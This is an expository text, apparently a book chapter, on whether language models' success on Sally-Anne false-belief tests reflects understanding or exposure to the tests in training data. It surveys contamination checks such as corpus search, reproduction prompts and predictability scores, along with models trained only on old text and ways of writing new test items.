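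Their experiment gives some idea of how well children who can follow such a plot do on a false-belief test. They asked 110 Japanese children aged three to six to arrange picture cards into stories. In four of the stories, someone loses something without noticing. For example, a girl puts down her teddy and turns away to pick a flower, a boy takes the teddy, and the girl is surprised to find it gone. This is most of the Sally-Anne plot. The children also took an unexpected-contents task, with a toy horse in a bandage box.

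The four-year-olds ordered these stories better than chance, but only 7 of the 28 passed the false-belief task. Across all ages, 33 children did well on the stories and failed the task, while 9 did the reverse. Some of the 33 were probably lucky, since a child who placed the cards at random would get at least three of the four stories right nearly a third of the time. Five months later, Sanefuji and Haryu retested 50 children who had failed. Those who had done well on the stories about unnoticed losses were more likely to pass this time, but skill with other kinds of story made no such difference. Following a plot about a mistaken character may help a child towards passing, but it is not enough by itself.

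### Three ways a model can have met the test

Besides stories about mistaken people, a language model's training data may contain the test items themselves or close variants of them. Researchers call this *contamination*. The term covers at least three situations with different consequences.

Suppose a researcher tests a model with this story. Priya leaves her scarf in the drawer and goes swimming. While she is out, Tom moves the scarf to the wardrobe. Where will Priya look for it?

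The model's training data may include *the exact item with its answer*. Perhaps a teacher posted the same story word for word on a website, followed by "Answer: the drawer". A model trained on that page might complete the story as it would a famous poem, from the wording alone, without using the information about who saw what. If the researcher swapped the drawer and the wardrobe, a model that was only repeating the page would still answer "the drawer", which would now be wrong.

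The model may instead have been trained on *the template with other names and objects*. In that case, nobody has published the story about Priya, but the training data include hundreds like it, such as one in which Owen leaves his torch in the tent and his sister moves it to the canoe. The model can't get the word "drawer" from these stories, but it could still learn the shortcut "name the first place". This shortcut gives the right answer about Priya even after the researcher swaps the furniture, but the wrong one if Priya watches Tom move the scarf.

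Finally, the model's training data may have included *a written explanation of the test*. For example, a textbook might say, "The correct answer is the place where the character left the object, because she did not see it move. Three-year-olds usually name the place where it is now." A model could apply this to Priya without training on a single complete story. This is harder to call cheating, because applying the explanation to unfamiliar stories requires working out what each character saw. A model that did so reliably in stories of every kind would be doing much of what the test is meant to measure. But a model might learn only to answer with "the place where the character left the object", which is the same shortcut it could learn from the template.

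A single web article about the Sally-Anne test usually contains the story, the answer and an explanation of the answer.

Computer scientists have also produced stories in bulk from templates. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) used a collection called ToMi, in which a program builds each Sally-Anne story from characters, an object and some containers, and adds irrelevant events. They tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and put up to 24 solved examples before each question. GPT-3 still answered at most 60% of the questions about beliefs correctly, compared with 90 to 100% of the questions about where the object was. Giving it more than four examples hardly helped.

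Two dozen solved cases on the template were not enough for GPT-3, but they were hard to exploit with a simple rule. The character had seen the move in half of the belief examples, so always naming the first place would have failed on half of them. A model's training data could also contain far more than two dozen such stories, whether or not its developer put them there on purpose.

### Eleven thousand citations

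Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised the problem when Kosinski's results first appeared. They argue in *How Not to Test GPT-3* (Marcus and Davis, 2023), a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog, that Kosinski had drawn the materials from some of the best-known experiments in developmental psychology. His sources were the two articles that introduced Maxi and the Smarties tube, which together had more than 11,000 citations in scientific publications. Many textbooks and at least seven English Wikipedia articles, including those on empathy and egocentrism, also discussed the experiments.

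Marcus and Davis write that GPT-3's training data certainly included Wikipedia and almost certainly included much of the other material. When they gave the model only the names of the studies, it described the experiments in detail. They were not surprised that such a model gave the right answers.

The researchers don't object to reusing famous materials with children, because it makes new results comparable with old ones and a psychologist can be "pretty certain" that the three-year-olds in a study have not read the papers. Nobody can be certain of this with an AI system, and they call reusing famous materials there "a really bad idea". They also tried a story in which somebody moves a bookmark instead of a toy. ChatGPT got it wrong, which they took as a sign that it had not grasped the general idea. This example is flawed, because a reader who comes back to a book can see where the bookmark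 is.

The figures make it very likely that GPT-3 was trained on descriptions of these experiments. But most of the 11,000 articles that cite Wimmer and Perner do so in a sentence, without retelling the story of Maxi, so the citation count measures the paper's fame rather than how often the answer appears. The Wikipedia articles and textbooks matter more, because they explain what happens and why.

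Kosinski used new scenarios rather than the original stories. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. The models are therefore unlikely to have answered the original versions of those forty tasks by recalling the exact items. Marcus and Davis mainly document exposure to explanations of the test, and probably to its template. That exposure still weakens the inference from a correct answer to an understanding of belief, but not through recall of exact items, as their remark about reading the papers might suggest.

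### Exposure and recall

Kosinski accepts that the models' training data probably included many of the classic tasks, and that recall probably explains some of their correct answers. The disagreement is about how many answers it explains. A model can be exposed to a task during training without relying on recall to answer it, just as someone who has read an explanation of long division can work out an answer without remembering the result.

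Kosinski's main evidence against recall is that each task included control stories and reversed versions. A model that remembered the ending of a similar story would have had to adapt it, which Kosinski thinks would take something like theory of mind. That is true of a remembered ending, but it is less clear for a remembered explanation, because the explanation already states what the answer depends on.

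Many models trained on a large part of the web still answer incorrectly, which suggests that exposure alone is not enough to produce correct answers. The smaller GPT-3 models solved none of Kosinski's tasks. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models whose weights are public, using 192 short passages in which a character either sees or misses an object being moved. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the original and new locations as the next word. Only 14 models reliably shifted towards the original location when the character had missed the move. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

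Scores rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The amount of training text made no detectable difference once size was taken into account. This counts slightly against the view that exposure explains everything, because more text should include more versions of the Sally and Anne story. But a larger network can also store more of its training text, so the advantage of size fits recall as well as it fits understanding. The sample also left out the strongest commercial models, whose success is the main subject of debate.

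These results show that exposure to this literature is not enough for a model to pass. They leave open whether a model that had never seen it would pass. Marcus and Davis note that one could in principle test this by retraining GPT-3 without it. Another approach is to look inside a model that passes. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, list memorised story structures among the possible explanations, but report that parts of one model track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, which a model that merely repeated stored answers would not need to do.

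### Learning about minds from stories

Kosinski's other reply is that exposure to somewhat similar material is "inevitable and central to our argument", since the proposal is that models may learn about minds from stories, as children seem to. Kosinski adds that people with very little exposure to language acquire theory of mind late.

There is decent evidence for the claim about people. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a leading view that children build their understanding of belief partly from language, through verbs such as "know" and "believe", conversation, and sentences that report a thought, such as "Dad thinks it's Tuesday". Shared reading seems especially useful. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* cites a study of children aged three to seven in which mothers' talk about thoughts and feelings during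 reading predicted the children's theory-of-mind scores a year later. The children's scores did not predict the mothers' talk, which makes it less likely that mothers were just responding to children who already understood.

Children hear stories about mistaken people before they take a false-belief test, so it would be unreasonable to require that a language model had never read one. Marcus and Davis had a narrower objection, which concerned text about the tests themselves. A child who has heard *Little Red Riding Hood* has learned that people can be fooled, but she still has to work out where Maxi, the boy in a standard false-belief test, will look. A textbook on child development gives the answer. Kosinski's reply addresses the worry about stories in general but does much less to address the one about textbooks.

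The line between the two is not sharp, though. According to *How Could Children's Storybooks Promote Empathy?*, the way mothers talk about a book helps children more than the book itself, and mothers typically elaborate on whatever they think the child has found unclear. A mother who explains that the girl goes in because she doesn't know about the wolf is giving much the same explanation as the textbook. We wouldn't call it cheating if that explanation later helped her child with the Sally and Anne test, but we would want to know whether the child could apply it to people and situations the mother never mentioned. It seems fair to ask the same of a model.

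### Adults who know the test

Some people have had all three kinds of exposure, such as a lecturer who has taught the Sally-Anne test for twenty years. If asked where Sally will look, she says "the basket", perhaps before the story is over. Her answer is correct, but we learn almost nothing from it, because she would have given it whether or not she had thought about Sally.

In terms of the earlier worked example, suppose we are 99% sure, before asking, that the lecturer can attribute false beliefs. If someone who knows the test as well as she does would say "basket" with or without that ability, the ratio of the two pass rates is 1, and we are still 99% sure after her answer. We are that confident because she hides birthday presents, notices when a student has misunderstood her, and explains jokes to people who miss them. Her knowing the answer by heart is not evidence that she lacks the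 ability.

We could make the lecturer's answer informative again by changing the story. If Sally watches the switch through a window and the lecturer still says "the basket", the lecturer was reciting, at least on that occasion. She would then have failed the question despite having the ability it tests.

Researchers who test adults take precautions of this kind. For a 2022 experiment, Trott and colleagues wrote new stories and gave each adult only one, so that nobody could learn the pattern from earlier stories. Of the 613 people who remained after attention checks, 82.7% answered correctly. Hardly any of the others can have lacked the ability to attribute a false belief. Wording can be a problem with adults too. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) advise psychologists who use written materials to check how predictable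 the wording alone makes a particular answer.

Familiarity can matter more than ability on a harder puzzle, such as the "muddy children" puzzle that Marcus and Davis mention. In its simplest form, two children each have mud on their forehead and can see only the other's. A parent says that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if she is muddy herself. Neither does. When the parent asks again, both know, because each realises that the other would have known at once if she had seen a clean forehead. Since the puzzle is difficult for people who have never heard it, and those who have can repeat the solution, a correct answer mostly shows that someone has met it before.

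When a model answers a familiar false-belief story correctly, the answer is very little evidence that it can reason about false beliefs, and no evidence that it can't. The same is true of the lecturer who already knows the story, but we can also draw on everything else we know about her and about people in general. For a model, the other evidence has to come largely from further tests, which it may also have seen in training. Outsiders usually can't tell which tests it has seen, because the companies behind the strongest models seldom disclose their training data.

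## Checking whether a model has met the test

Some developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI releases the text behind its OLMo models, and EleutherAI, a research group, trained its Pythia models on a public collection called the Pile. A researcher who tests one of these models can search that text for false-belief stories. With most other models, the researcher has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on such stories.

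### Searching the training text

The simplest search looks for word-for-word overlap between a test item and the corpus, meaning the whole body of training text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index that makes 46 terabytes of text searchable within seconds, including the Pile and three large web crawls from early 2025. Their check cuts a test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word, and looks up every piece:

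η = (number of pieces that occur in the corpus) / (number of pieces)

An item with η below 20% counts as clean, one between 20% and 80% as suspicious, and one at 80% or above as dirty. Xu and colleagues ran the check on 24 widely used test sets and found more than trivial contamination in 12 of them. Most of the questions they found appeared together with the correct answer. The check can raise false alarms on reading tests because it looks up the passage rather than the question, so a passage copied from Wikipedia will match even if nobody has posted the question and its answer.

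Exposures that the check misses are the bigger problem for false-belief stories. Suppose the corpus contains this version of the Sally-Anne story: "Sally puts her marble in the basket and goes out for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box. Where will Sally look for her marble?" A test item with the same wording scores 100%. If the researcher renames the characters Priya and Tom, 8 of the item's 24 pieces still match, so it scores 33% and counts as suspicious.

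Now the researcher also changes the marble to a scarf, the basket to a drawer and the box to a wardrobe. The longest stretch the two stories still share is "and goes out for a walk. While she is away," which is 45 characters long with the spaces at both ends. This is too short to contain a 50-character piece, so all 26 pieces of the new item are missing from the corpus, η is zero, and the search classifies the item as clean. But the events still happen in the same order, and the shortcut "name the first place" still works. Replacing five words was enough to avoid a match because these stories repeat their names and objects so often. Shorter pieces would match the sentence about the walk, but they would also match unrelated stories in which somebody goes for a walk.

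In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such searches miss. They paired test items with passages from Olmo 3's training data that pose the same problem in different words. They then applied the filters that developers have described for several models, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. On one of the two sets of programming problems, all the filters together removed 0.57%. The example of Priya's scarf suggests that the filters would do no better on stories.

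Spiesberger and colleagues found the duplicates by searching for texts with similar meaning. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. It picked out the training texts closest to each test item, and the researchers then used a language model to identify the real duplicates among them. This kind of search could find the template and written explanations of the test as well as exact copies.

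The judge makes mistakes too. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it recognised at least 96% of the equivalent pairs. Where one problem merely contained the other, it missed 16.5% of the pairs in one set and 30.4% in the other. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. If only 10 of 1,000 candidates are real duplicates, a 5.5% error rate on the other 990 adds about 54 false ones. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model check the pairs the judge accepted.

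Cost also limited the search, which covered all of Olmo 3's later training data but only a 1% random sample of the much larger body of text from its first stage of training. If the full first-stage text contained fifty Sally-Anne stories, a 1% sample would include none of them about 60% of the time.

Nobody appears to have published a count of Sally-Anne stories in the Pile or in the OLMo corpora. Spiesberger and colleagues worked with programming problems, logic puzzles and a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Xu and colleagues searched for five categories of test, ranging from mathematics to reading comprehension, but none was for theory of mind. A rough count would take little effort, because anyone can search their index for a phrase such as "Where will Sally look" on a public web page. The Pile includes Wikipedia, so a search would almost certainly find explanations of the test.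 It is much less clear how many stories with the same template but different names and objects a model such as Pythia trained on.

### Asking the model to reproduce the test

If the training text is secret, a researcher can ask the model to write out the test and compare the result with the published version. In *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the instruction "Give a Sally-Anne Test example and its answer." Both models produced the familiar story, with the marble, the basket, the box and the right answer. This shows that they had trained on the story in some form, but not that they rely on recall when they take the test.

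*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed check of this kind on theory-of-mind tests. The researchers checked whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with open weights, could reproduce items from three published test sets. One was ToMi, the program-generated Sally-Anne stories that Sap and colleagues had given to GPT-3. The other two, FANToM and NegotiationToM, consist of longer conversations. The researchers either named a test set and asked for an example with its answer, or gave the first sentence of a published item and asked for the exact next sentence. They made 100 attempts in each of five languages, and people judged whether the output matched.

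Neither model ever produced a match for FANToM or NegotiationToM. For ToMi, the numbers of matches in 100 attempts were:

| Request and model | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an example (DeepSeek R1) | 30 | 33 | 23 | 25 | 18 |
| Write an example (GPT-4o) | 36 | 34 | 25 | 9 | 13 |
| Give the next sentence (DeepSeek R1) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the next sentence (GPT-4o) | 12 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

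These are the clearest signs so far that strong models were trained on a published set of false-belief stories, though they are hard to interpret exactly. Chan and colleagues write that the output matched ToMi's story patterns "or even data instances", so the counts mix knowledge of the template with recall of particular items. A model that knows only the template will sometimes produce a real ToMi sentence by chance, because the program that generated the stories used a small set of parts. The Chinese results also suggest this mix. ToMi is in English, and Chan's team made the Chinese version themselves, so a model that produces a matching story in Chinese has either translated one or built it from the template.

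Researchers could measure how often models match a story's continuation by luck by running ToMi's program again and asking the models to continue the new, unpublished stories. If the models matched these about as often as the published ones, the matches would be evidence of exposure to the template but not to the published items.

A result of zero is even harder to interpret, because a model may have trained on a text without being able to recite it, and the training may still improve its answers. If a request produces no match in 100 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident only that this request succeeds less than about 3% of the time. *MuSeToM* (2026) reports the same two checks on stories from two other theory-of-mind test sets, BigToM and OpenToM. It found no direct contamination, but adds that contamination "cannot be completely ruled out".

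Asking a model for the name and purpose of the test is a better way to find out whether it has trained on explanations of the test. GPT-3 described the experiments for Marcus and Davis, and a model that can give the right answer and explain why three-year-olds get it wrong has almost certainly trained on such an explanation. The researcher has to compare the description with the real experiment, because models also generate plausible but false accounts of studies that were not in their training data.

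### Measuring how predictable the text is

Because training raises the probabilities that a model gives to its training text, a researcher with access to those probabilities can look for published items that the model finds suspiciously easy to predict. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, use a common measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

bits per byte = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

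Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gives the first token, *p*₂ is the probability it gives the second token given the first, and so on. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so every unexpected token adds a lot to the total. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total to bits, and dividing by the length lets researchers compare short texts with long ones. In plain English text, one byte is one character.

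A sentence of 60 one-byte characters might contain 12 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 32, each contributes 5 bits, and the sentence scores 60 bits over 60 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If training on the sentence has raised each probability to 1 in 4, each token contributes 2 bits, and the score falls to 24 bits over 60 bytes, or 0.4 bits per byte.

Luo and colleagues trained a model on text from 1700 to 1913 and measured how well it predicted 2,344 short descriptions of historical events. It predicted events after 1913 less well than earlier ones, while a modern model, Llama 3.1, predicted all periods about equally well. So the score reflects what a model has trained on, at least when averaged over many texts. The score for a single text is weak evidence of whether the model trained on it, because a dull sentence is easy to predict even if it is new, and an odd one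 may remain hard to predict after training.

To check whether a model has trained on a false-belief test, a researcher can pair each published story with a new one of the same length and style, and compare how predictable the two are to the model. If the model has trained on none of the stories and the pairs are well matched, the published story should be more predictable in about half of the pairs. With forty pairs, that would happen in thirty or more only about once in a thousand experiments. The hard part is matching the stories, because new ones with rarer names or odder containers will be less predictable for that reason alone, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model has trained on the published ones.

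Heavy exposure to the template causes the opposite error. A model that has trained on thousands of stories about moved objects will also predict the new stories well, so the difference between old and new will shrink. The measure is therefore useful mainly for finding exact items or close copies.

### Comparing scores on old and new items

With any chatbot, a researcher can also compare the model's scores on published and reworded items, or on items written before and after its training data ends. A much better score on the published or earlier items suggests that the model recalls their answers. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a study by Max van Duijn and colleagues, built this comparison into its test, giving eleven models and 73 children new versions of standard tasks that differed from the originals to varying degrees.

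Ivanova (2023), in *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models*, advises against minor rewording, because a model may still answer a famous item by association after one noun has changed. The new version also has to be as difficult as the original. If it is clumsier or has a less familiar setting, scores may fall for reasons unrelated to recall, so people should take both versions too.

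Comparing a model's scores on test items it has trained on with its scores on similar items it hasn't can miss most of the inflation caused by the training. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half the items of several test sets and then tested it on both halves. On the reasoning stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, so anyone comparing them would have found no gap and concluded that the score was sound. On a set of programming problems, training on exact copies added 17 points on the items the model had trained on and 9 points on the others, so the 8-point gap was less than half of the inflation on the trained items.

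Little of the gain came from better general reasoning. Training on texts that covered similar topics but were not duplicates hardly changed the scores. Scores on a related set of detective stories did not improve either, although Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those from the start. Even when the researchers mixed in reworded duplicates at a rate of only 4 in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate, scores on unseen reasoning stories rose by 10 or 11 points.

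In false-belief testing, equal scores on old and new items are evidence that a model isn't recalling the old ones, but almost no evidence about whether it relies on the plot template they share. Chen and colleagues wrote all their test items themselves to keep them out of any model's training data. GPT-4 scored more than ten points below people on the whole test, but one version of it scored above people on the false-belief stories. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of such stories that already exist and to their fixed plot.

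Comparisons by date also require reliable dates. According to Kosinski's dates, the forty tasks were too new to be in the models' training data. Ivanova considers GPT-4's good score on them uninformative because it was tested after the first version of the study had appeared and been widely discussed, and so had probably trained on the tasks. Both could be right about different stages of training. A stated cut-off usually applies to the main body of text, and a developer can add newer examples when it later trains the model to be an assistant. OpenAI has not published enough to establish whether GPT-4 trained on the tasks.

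Testing a model on an item can also spoil that item for later tests, because the company may use the questions researchers submit to update its model. Hu and colleagues call this "training away".

### Why open training data matters

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists roughly forty theory-of-mind tests. More than half have their data online, including Kosinski's tasks, ToMi and BigToM, so developers who collect text from the web could easily collect these tests too, on purpose or not.

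If a developer keeps its training text secret, outsiders can't search it by wording or by meaning. If it also withholds the model's probabilities, they can't measure how predictable an item is, and comparisons by date depend on trusting the company. The remaining check is to ask the model to reproduce the test, which can reveal exposure but can't rule it out. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a typical case, used public test sets and could not verify whether the models had trained on them. Trott and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to detect contamination in closed models.

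In their post for Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis asked companies to publish details of how they train and update their models. They also asked for a way to mark a test item so that no developer would train on it. Such a mark would help only if nobody copied or reworded the item.

Open weights let anyone download and run a model. They give researchers the model's probabilities and a fixed version to test, but not the text it was trained on. Of the five families of open models that Trott and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 and Pythia have published training data.

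The OLMo 2 and Pythia model families also come with checkpoints, copies of each model saved at intervals during training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave false-belief stories to checkpoints from both families. The two larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), rose above chance late in the main stage of training. Pythia models of similar size, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance throughout. Later training as an assistant markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model further on stories that ended with where the character looks and didn't mention what the character thinks.

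Since the training data are public, somebody could look up which texts the model processed just before its scores rose, and whether the examples used to train it as an assistant include false-belief stories. With a closed model, outsiders couldn't check the training data for the cause of such a rise. Public data also let people find and correct mistakes. Olmo 3's developers had filtered out test items, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that its later training data still contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of a set of logic puzzles that the developers had used to report the model's abilities. The developers have since fixed the error.

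The open models are weaker, though, and none that Trott and colleagues tested matched people. A clean result for such a model would not show whether a leading commercial model answers from recall. It could show how much exposure it takes to change the scores, which researchers could then use to judge models whose data they can't inspect.

### Training a model without the literature

Training a model without the false-belief literature would be the most direct way to find out whether models need it. Marcus and Davis raised this possibility for GPT-3 in 2023, but wrote that in practice "that isn't going to happen."

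Besides the cost, removing the literature from the training data is difficult because it has to be found first, and filters based on wording miss most reworded copies. Training only on text from before a cut-off date avoids this problem. Wimmer and Perner published the first false-belief experiment in 1983, so a model trained only on much older text can't have trained on the test, psychologists' template for it, or any explanation of it. It will still have trained on plenty of stories about mistaken people, such as fairy tales, farces and detective novels.

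Such models now exist. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Anyone can download both models, and the release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. The model that Luo and colleagues trained on text up to 1913 is also public. It has 7 billion parameters, and its training corpus contains 54 billion tokens.

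The materials for the experiment exist, but nobody seems to have published the result. Levine and colleagues tested their model on language understanding, arithmetic, general knowledge and simple programming. Luo and colleagues used school science questions, a task about choosing the most likely ending of a passage, and historical events. Neither group reports a false-belief test. Running Trott and colleagues' 192 short passages on talkie and its twin would take little compute.

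Comparing talkie with its modern twin might be uninformative at this scale. Talkie was trained on roughly as much text as the Pythia models, which failed the false-belief stories even though their text came largely from the web. Talkie's text was also worse, because software read it from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works, or 70% as efficiently after the text had simple cleaning. On the task of choosing the most likely ending, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2, a model from 2019. If the modern twin also performs at chance on false-belief stories, the comparison can't show whether the literature matters.

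This may change with larger models. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model at the level of GPT-3, and they estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train one at the level of GPT-3.5. The answers of a GPT-3.5 model started the dispute over Kosinski's tasks.

A cut-off date does not keep out all later material. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations because the filters missed some modern documents with wrong dates, or modern introductions to old books. Newer models also helped turn talkie into a chatbot. One version of Claude graded its replies, and another held practice conversations with it. Researchers who want to test false beliefs should therefore use the version from before this stage, and check whether it can describe the Sally-Anne test when asked.

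If a sufficiently large model trained on old text named the place where Sally left her marble, and named the new place in stories where she had watched the move, that would show that a model can answer both kinds of story correctly without the literature. If only the modern twin succeeded, the reason might be the literature, cleaner text, or the greater amount of everyday conversation on the web. Researchers could separate these explanations by training one copy of the old-text model further on a few thousand false-belief stories, written in the language of the 1920s, and a second copy on the same number of ordinary stories. If only the first copy matched the twin's scores, and only on stories that share the template, that would be strong evidence that exposure to the template can produce those scores.

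## Writing new test items

Most researchers can't train their own large model, but they can write new stories. A model can't recall the answer to a story it never trained on, so a new story seems to put it in the same position as a child who has never heard of Sally. How well this works depends on what is new about the story.

### Four grades of novelty

The table takes the Sally-Anne story through four changes, with a passport in place of the marble.

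| What is new | The story | Right answer | A shortcut that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and objects | Omar leaves his passport in the desk and goes to lunch. Lena moves it to the safe. Where will Omar look for it? | The desk | Name the first place |
| Order of events | Omar leaves his passport in the desk. He watches Lena move it to the safe, then goes to lunch. While he is out, she moves it to her bag. Where will Omar look for it? | The safe | Name the last place mentioned before the owner leaves |
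| Reason for the mistake | Omar's passport is in the desk. Lena has one that looks the same. Omar sees her put hers in the safe and takes it for his own. Where will he look for his passport? | The safe | Name the place where the object isn't |
| Form of question | Omar's passport is in the desk, and Lena's looks the same. Lena wants Omar to look in the safe first, but she may not speak to him or touch his passport. What could she do? | Let him see her put her own passport in the safe | None of these |

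The first version protects only against recall of the exact item. The second breaks the template, so a model that has learned to name the first place will get it wrong. In the third, nobody leaves and nobody moves Omar's passport, so very little of the template remains. The fourth no longer offers a choice between two places, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

The later versions have drawbacks, though. Lena's problem requires planning as well as an understanding of belief, and someone has to judge whether an unexpected answer would work. These are *auxiliary demands*, things a task requires besides the ability it is meant to test. If a model fails the first version, it probably has trouble with false beliefs or with very simple stories, but a failure on the fourth may only reflect poor planning.

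It therefore makes sense to use several kinds of item together. According to Ivanova, success on twenty theory-of-mind tasks that differ in content and structure is much better evidence than success on one, because a single shortcut is unlikely to work on all of them. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) likewise recommends using methods from developmental psychology to find out what abstractions lie behind a model's answers.

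### New stories for GPT-4 and its contemporaries

The 2023 study by van Duijn and colleagues, which compared eleven models with children, similarly ranked its stories by how far they departed from the published versions. The published story was "deviation 0". Deviation 1 changed little more than names and objects, much as Kosinski's purpose-written tasks did. Deviation 2 was a completely new scenario that tested the same phenomenon. Van Dijk's *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025) reprints the study as a chapter.

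Most of the larger models trained to follow instructions beat seven- and eight-year-olds on the ordinary Sally-Anne test. The researchers also used a second-order test, which asks what one character thinks another character believes. In it, an ice-cream man moves his van and tells both Sally and Anne, but Sally doesn't know that Anne has heard. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better than the children on the published story. At deviation 2, both models scored well below the children, even though the children averaged only 0.23 out of 1. The children's score also counted their explanations, which they had to type.

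Rewriting did not always lower scores. On the Strange Stories, a test about white lies, sarcasm and practical jokes, the larger models did about as well on the new scenarios as on the old ones. So unfamiliar wording alone doesn't explain the drop. But the study compares the models with the same average score for children however much the test was changed, so it can't show whether the new ice-cream story was also harder for people.

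In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a LLaMA-2 model with people on five kinds of test. They wrote new items with the same logic and structure as the originals but different details. GPT-4 did well on both old and new items, except on stories about a *faux pas*, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact.

The referees disagreed about what this showed, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. One thought the results conclusively demonstrated theory of mind at a human level. Another considered success on decades-old tests only a "sanity check" and thought the argument should rest on the new items. But this referee complained that the new false-belief stories all followed the old formula, which puts them in the first row of the table.

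This referee offered a counterexample. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, with concert tickets in the side pocket. While Anna is away, Beth thinks about taking the tickets out but doesn't. She moves them to the front pocket after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. That answer is defensible because the story leaves open whether Anna was watching, though it looks as if the model followed the template. Strachan's team responded by giving 15 altered stories to the models and to 750 people, who also had trouble with some of them.

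Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, wanted many more items than a person could write. They drew up a causal template, a plan of the causes and effects in a false-belief story. In the template, a character wants something, acts, sees the result and forms a belief. An event then changes the situation, and the character either sees it or doesn't. GPT-4 filled in each part with a sentence. In one item, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk.

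Because every part is a separate sentence, a program can combine the parts into different tests. The story can include a sentence saying that Noor saw the swap or one saying that she didn't, and the question can be about what she believes or what she will do. The researchers made 25 versions from each of 200 completed plans, for a total of 5,000 items in the BigToM test set.

Test writers could also ask the question backwards, by describing what Noor does and asking what she believes. If she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher, she presumably thinks it is oat milk. When asked what a character believed after seeing or missing an event, GPT-4 got both the true-belief and the false-belief version right 97% of the time. On backward questions, it scored 86% when the character knew the facts and 53% when she was mistaken, while people scored 82% and 72%.

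The researchers then showed GPT-4 one solved example, which involved a false belief. Its score on backward questions about mistaken characters rose to 85%, but its score on the others fell to 68%. So the example made GPT-4 more inclined to answer that the character was mistaken. It also improved GPT-4's answers somewhat, since the share of cases in which GPT-4 got both versions right rose from 40% to 53%.

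GPT-4 wrote the items it was tested on, which seems circular. Gandhi and colleagues reply that a model that can write a plausible situation may still be unable to infer a part that has been left out. They also had another model, Claude 2, write a set of items. GPT-4 scored about the same on these as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did, so it probably didn't benefit from having written the items. They concede that the sentences in BigToM's items resemble one another, which limits how much new items can differ from earlier ones.

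### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models answer nearly all items of the familiar kinds correctly. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45 and 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On questions of the kinds used in earlier tests for models, the average score across all the models was mostly between 90 and 100%. On the kinds that *CogToM* added, many questions had averages below 60%.

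Some of the added tasks were new only to language model testing. The "yummy-yucky" task, about people who like different foods, comes from a 1997 psychology article, and the models averaged around 60% on it. Evidently a model can train on the psychological literature and still do badly on a task described there. But difficulty may explain part of the gap between old and new kinds of task. The models did worst on questions about what someone else perceives, with a median of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

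Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, compared language models' scores on the Sally-Anne story and on partly random stories of the same length. Their program, StorySim, generates stories by fixing a few key events and filling in the rest at random. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on the Sally-Anne story told in five events. On the StorySim stories, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

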